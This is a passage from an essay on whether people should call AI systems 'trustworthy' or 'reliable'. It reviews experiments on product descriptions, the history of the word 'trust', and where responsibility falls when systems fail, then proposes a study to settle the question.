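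Preferences varied by product. For both recommender systems and personal assistants, participants chose the human-like version about 56% of the time. They preferred the plain versions of both drones in the first study but not in the second. Of two competing legal products, one did better with the human-like description and the other with the plain one. Inie and colleagues infer that the product matters more than the language alone. Perhaps people prefer personal assistants that sound human and drones that don't, though the experiment was not designed to explain the pattern.

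This evidence bears on Ryan's argument only indirectly. Every participant answered a question about trust, so the experiment cannot show what happens when companies avoid the word. Participants also compared products by reading sales pitches of under 80 words, without being able to use them. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry you went through that" may affect someone in ways that a sales pitch does not.

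### Years of repetition

Both experiments recorded what people thought shortly after reading a few short texts, and Inie and colleagues list the study's reliance on momentary choices among its limitations. Seeing the phrase "trusted AI" on a phone every day for years might gradually change how someone thinks of the phone, even if the effect of one reading is too small to detect. The participants had also seen advertisements for AI before the experiments, so the group that read about "reliable AI" had already been exposed to the word "trusted".

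Repetition can also weaken a word's meaning. Hardly anyone who buys a smartphone thinks the phone is clever. "Trustworthy" might likewise become a label that people see on every product and no longer notice.

The history of the word gives some support to each side. Paaßen and colleagues summarise the historian Ute Frevert's study of German documents. In the eighteenth century people mostly wrote of trust in God, in the nineteenth more of trust among family and friends, and in the twentieth they extended the word to organisations, employers and politicians. Frevert thinks that those who appeal to trust make impersonal dealings seem human and personal, and profit from it. Critics say something very similar about AI companies. But she also finds that the word lost some of its moral tone as people applied it to functions and competence, although it later became a mainly moral term again. Extending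 the word to AI might therefore change how people see machines, or it might change what they mean by "trust".

### What people would lose with the word

Paaßen and colleagues agree with Ryan that talk of trustworthy AI adds to the tendency to see AI as human. But their defence of distrust gives a reason to keep the vocabulary. They imagine a health insurer that uses a scoring system to estimate customers' risk of illness and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. Even if the scores are accurate, a customer may still have good reason to distrust the system, because the insurer makes money if the scores are too high. As in Viehoff's argument for keeping distrust, "unreliable" would not express the customer's concern.

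The vocabulary of trust may also show who depends on whom. "Reliable" describes a system, but trust and distrust are attitudes that somebody has, so these words invite the question of who is trusting whom, and with what. A critic can reply that "rely" works in the same way. "The insurer relies on the score to set your premium" states who depends on what without making the score sound like a person.

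The critic is right about dependence, but the word "rely" leaves open whether anyone is still checking. Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a patient dies after the program puts her at the back of the queue. An inquiry finds that the staff relied on the program. That would be true whether a nurse had reviewed every list or nobody had looked at one for months. On Nguyen's account, the staff trusted the program only in the second case. An inquiry that asks when the staff began to trust it, and who told them they could, will find people to hold responsible, some of them perhaps at the company. Used this way, the word "trust" helps place responsibility where Ryan wants it.

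Talk of trusting AI may put responsibility on the wrong people. Ryan worries that companies will blame the machine, but they may find it easier to blame the user. A company can print "do not trust the output without checking" under every answer and, after a failure, say that the user trusted the system too much.

Some defences of trust in machines add to Ryan's worry. According to *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, which discusses care robots, trust in a robot can counter the vulnerability of the people it looks after, partly because it allows them to delegate responsibility. An old man is better off if he no longer has to remember his tablets, but if the robot fails to remind him, a person has to answer for the mistake because the robot cannot.

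Avoiding familiar words can mislead people too. Some of Inie and colleagues' participants did not realise that the plainly described products were AI. One, who had read that a product used "automatic pattern matching", would trust it with their data more than "any AI". Another thought a legal product was likely to be more accurate because it did not use neural networks, which the plain description had called "weighted networks".

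### A study that could decide

To choose between Ryan's case and the opposing one, researchers would need to follow people who use a system. They could give several thousand people the same assistant, perhaps for planning journeys or managing household bills. Therapy would be the wrong setting, since nobody should expose distressed people to language that might mislead them. For six months, one group would see help pages and messages about "trusting" the assistant, another would see the same text with "relying on", and a third would see neither term.

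At the end, all participants would read about a serious failure of the assistant at another company, where the developer had skipped a test, the company had stopped reviewing the results, and the user had ignored a warning. They would rate how much blame the assistant, the developer, the company and the user each deserved, on separate scales. If they instead divided 100 points among the four, any increase for the assistant would automatically reduce someone else's share, so the scoring method itself would create the diversion of blame that the study was meant to test for.

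The researchers should also record what people do. *Why we believe chatbots* defines trust in a chatbot as willingness to act on its output without independent verification, so they could count how often users check an answer before acting on it. They could also ask users whether anybody at the company reviews the assistant's work, and compare their answers with the facts.

| Measure | If Ryan is right | If the opposing case is right |
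|---|---|---|
| Blame for the developer | Lowest in the "trust" group | No lower in the "trust" group, or higher |
| Belief that the assistant cares about the user | Highest in the "trust" group | Much the same in every group |
| Checking answers before acting on them | Least common in the "trust" group | At least as common in the "trust" group |
| Knowing who reviews the assistant's work | No better in the "trust" group | Best in the "trust" group |

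The study would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as those on Dorsch and Deroy's story ratings, about a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect that small might not seem worth a change of vocabulary unless it grew over the six months, which researchers could check by asking the same questions every few weeks.

Results for users would not settle whether the word affects developers, who are the people Bryson's remark is about. Researchers could ask teams of engineers to review the same flawed system, telling some to make it "trustworthy" and others to make it "reliable", with otherwise identical instructions. They could then count how many flaws each team reported and how many it accepted responsibility for fixing.
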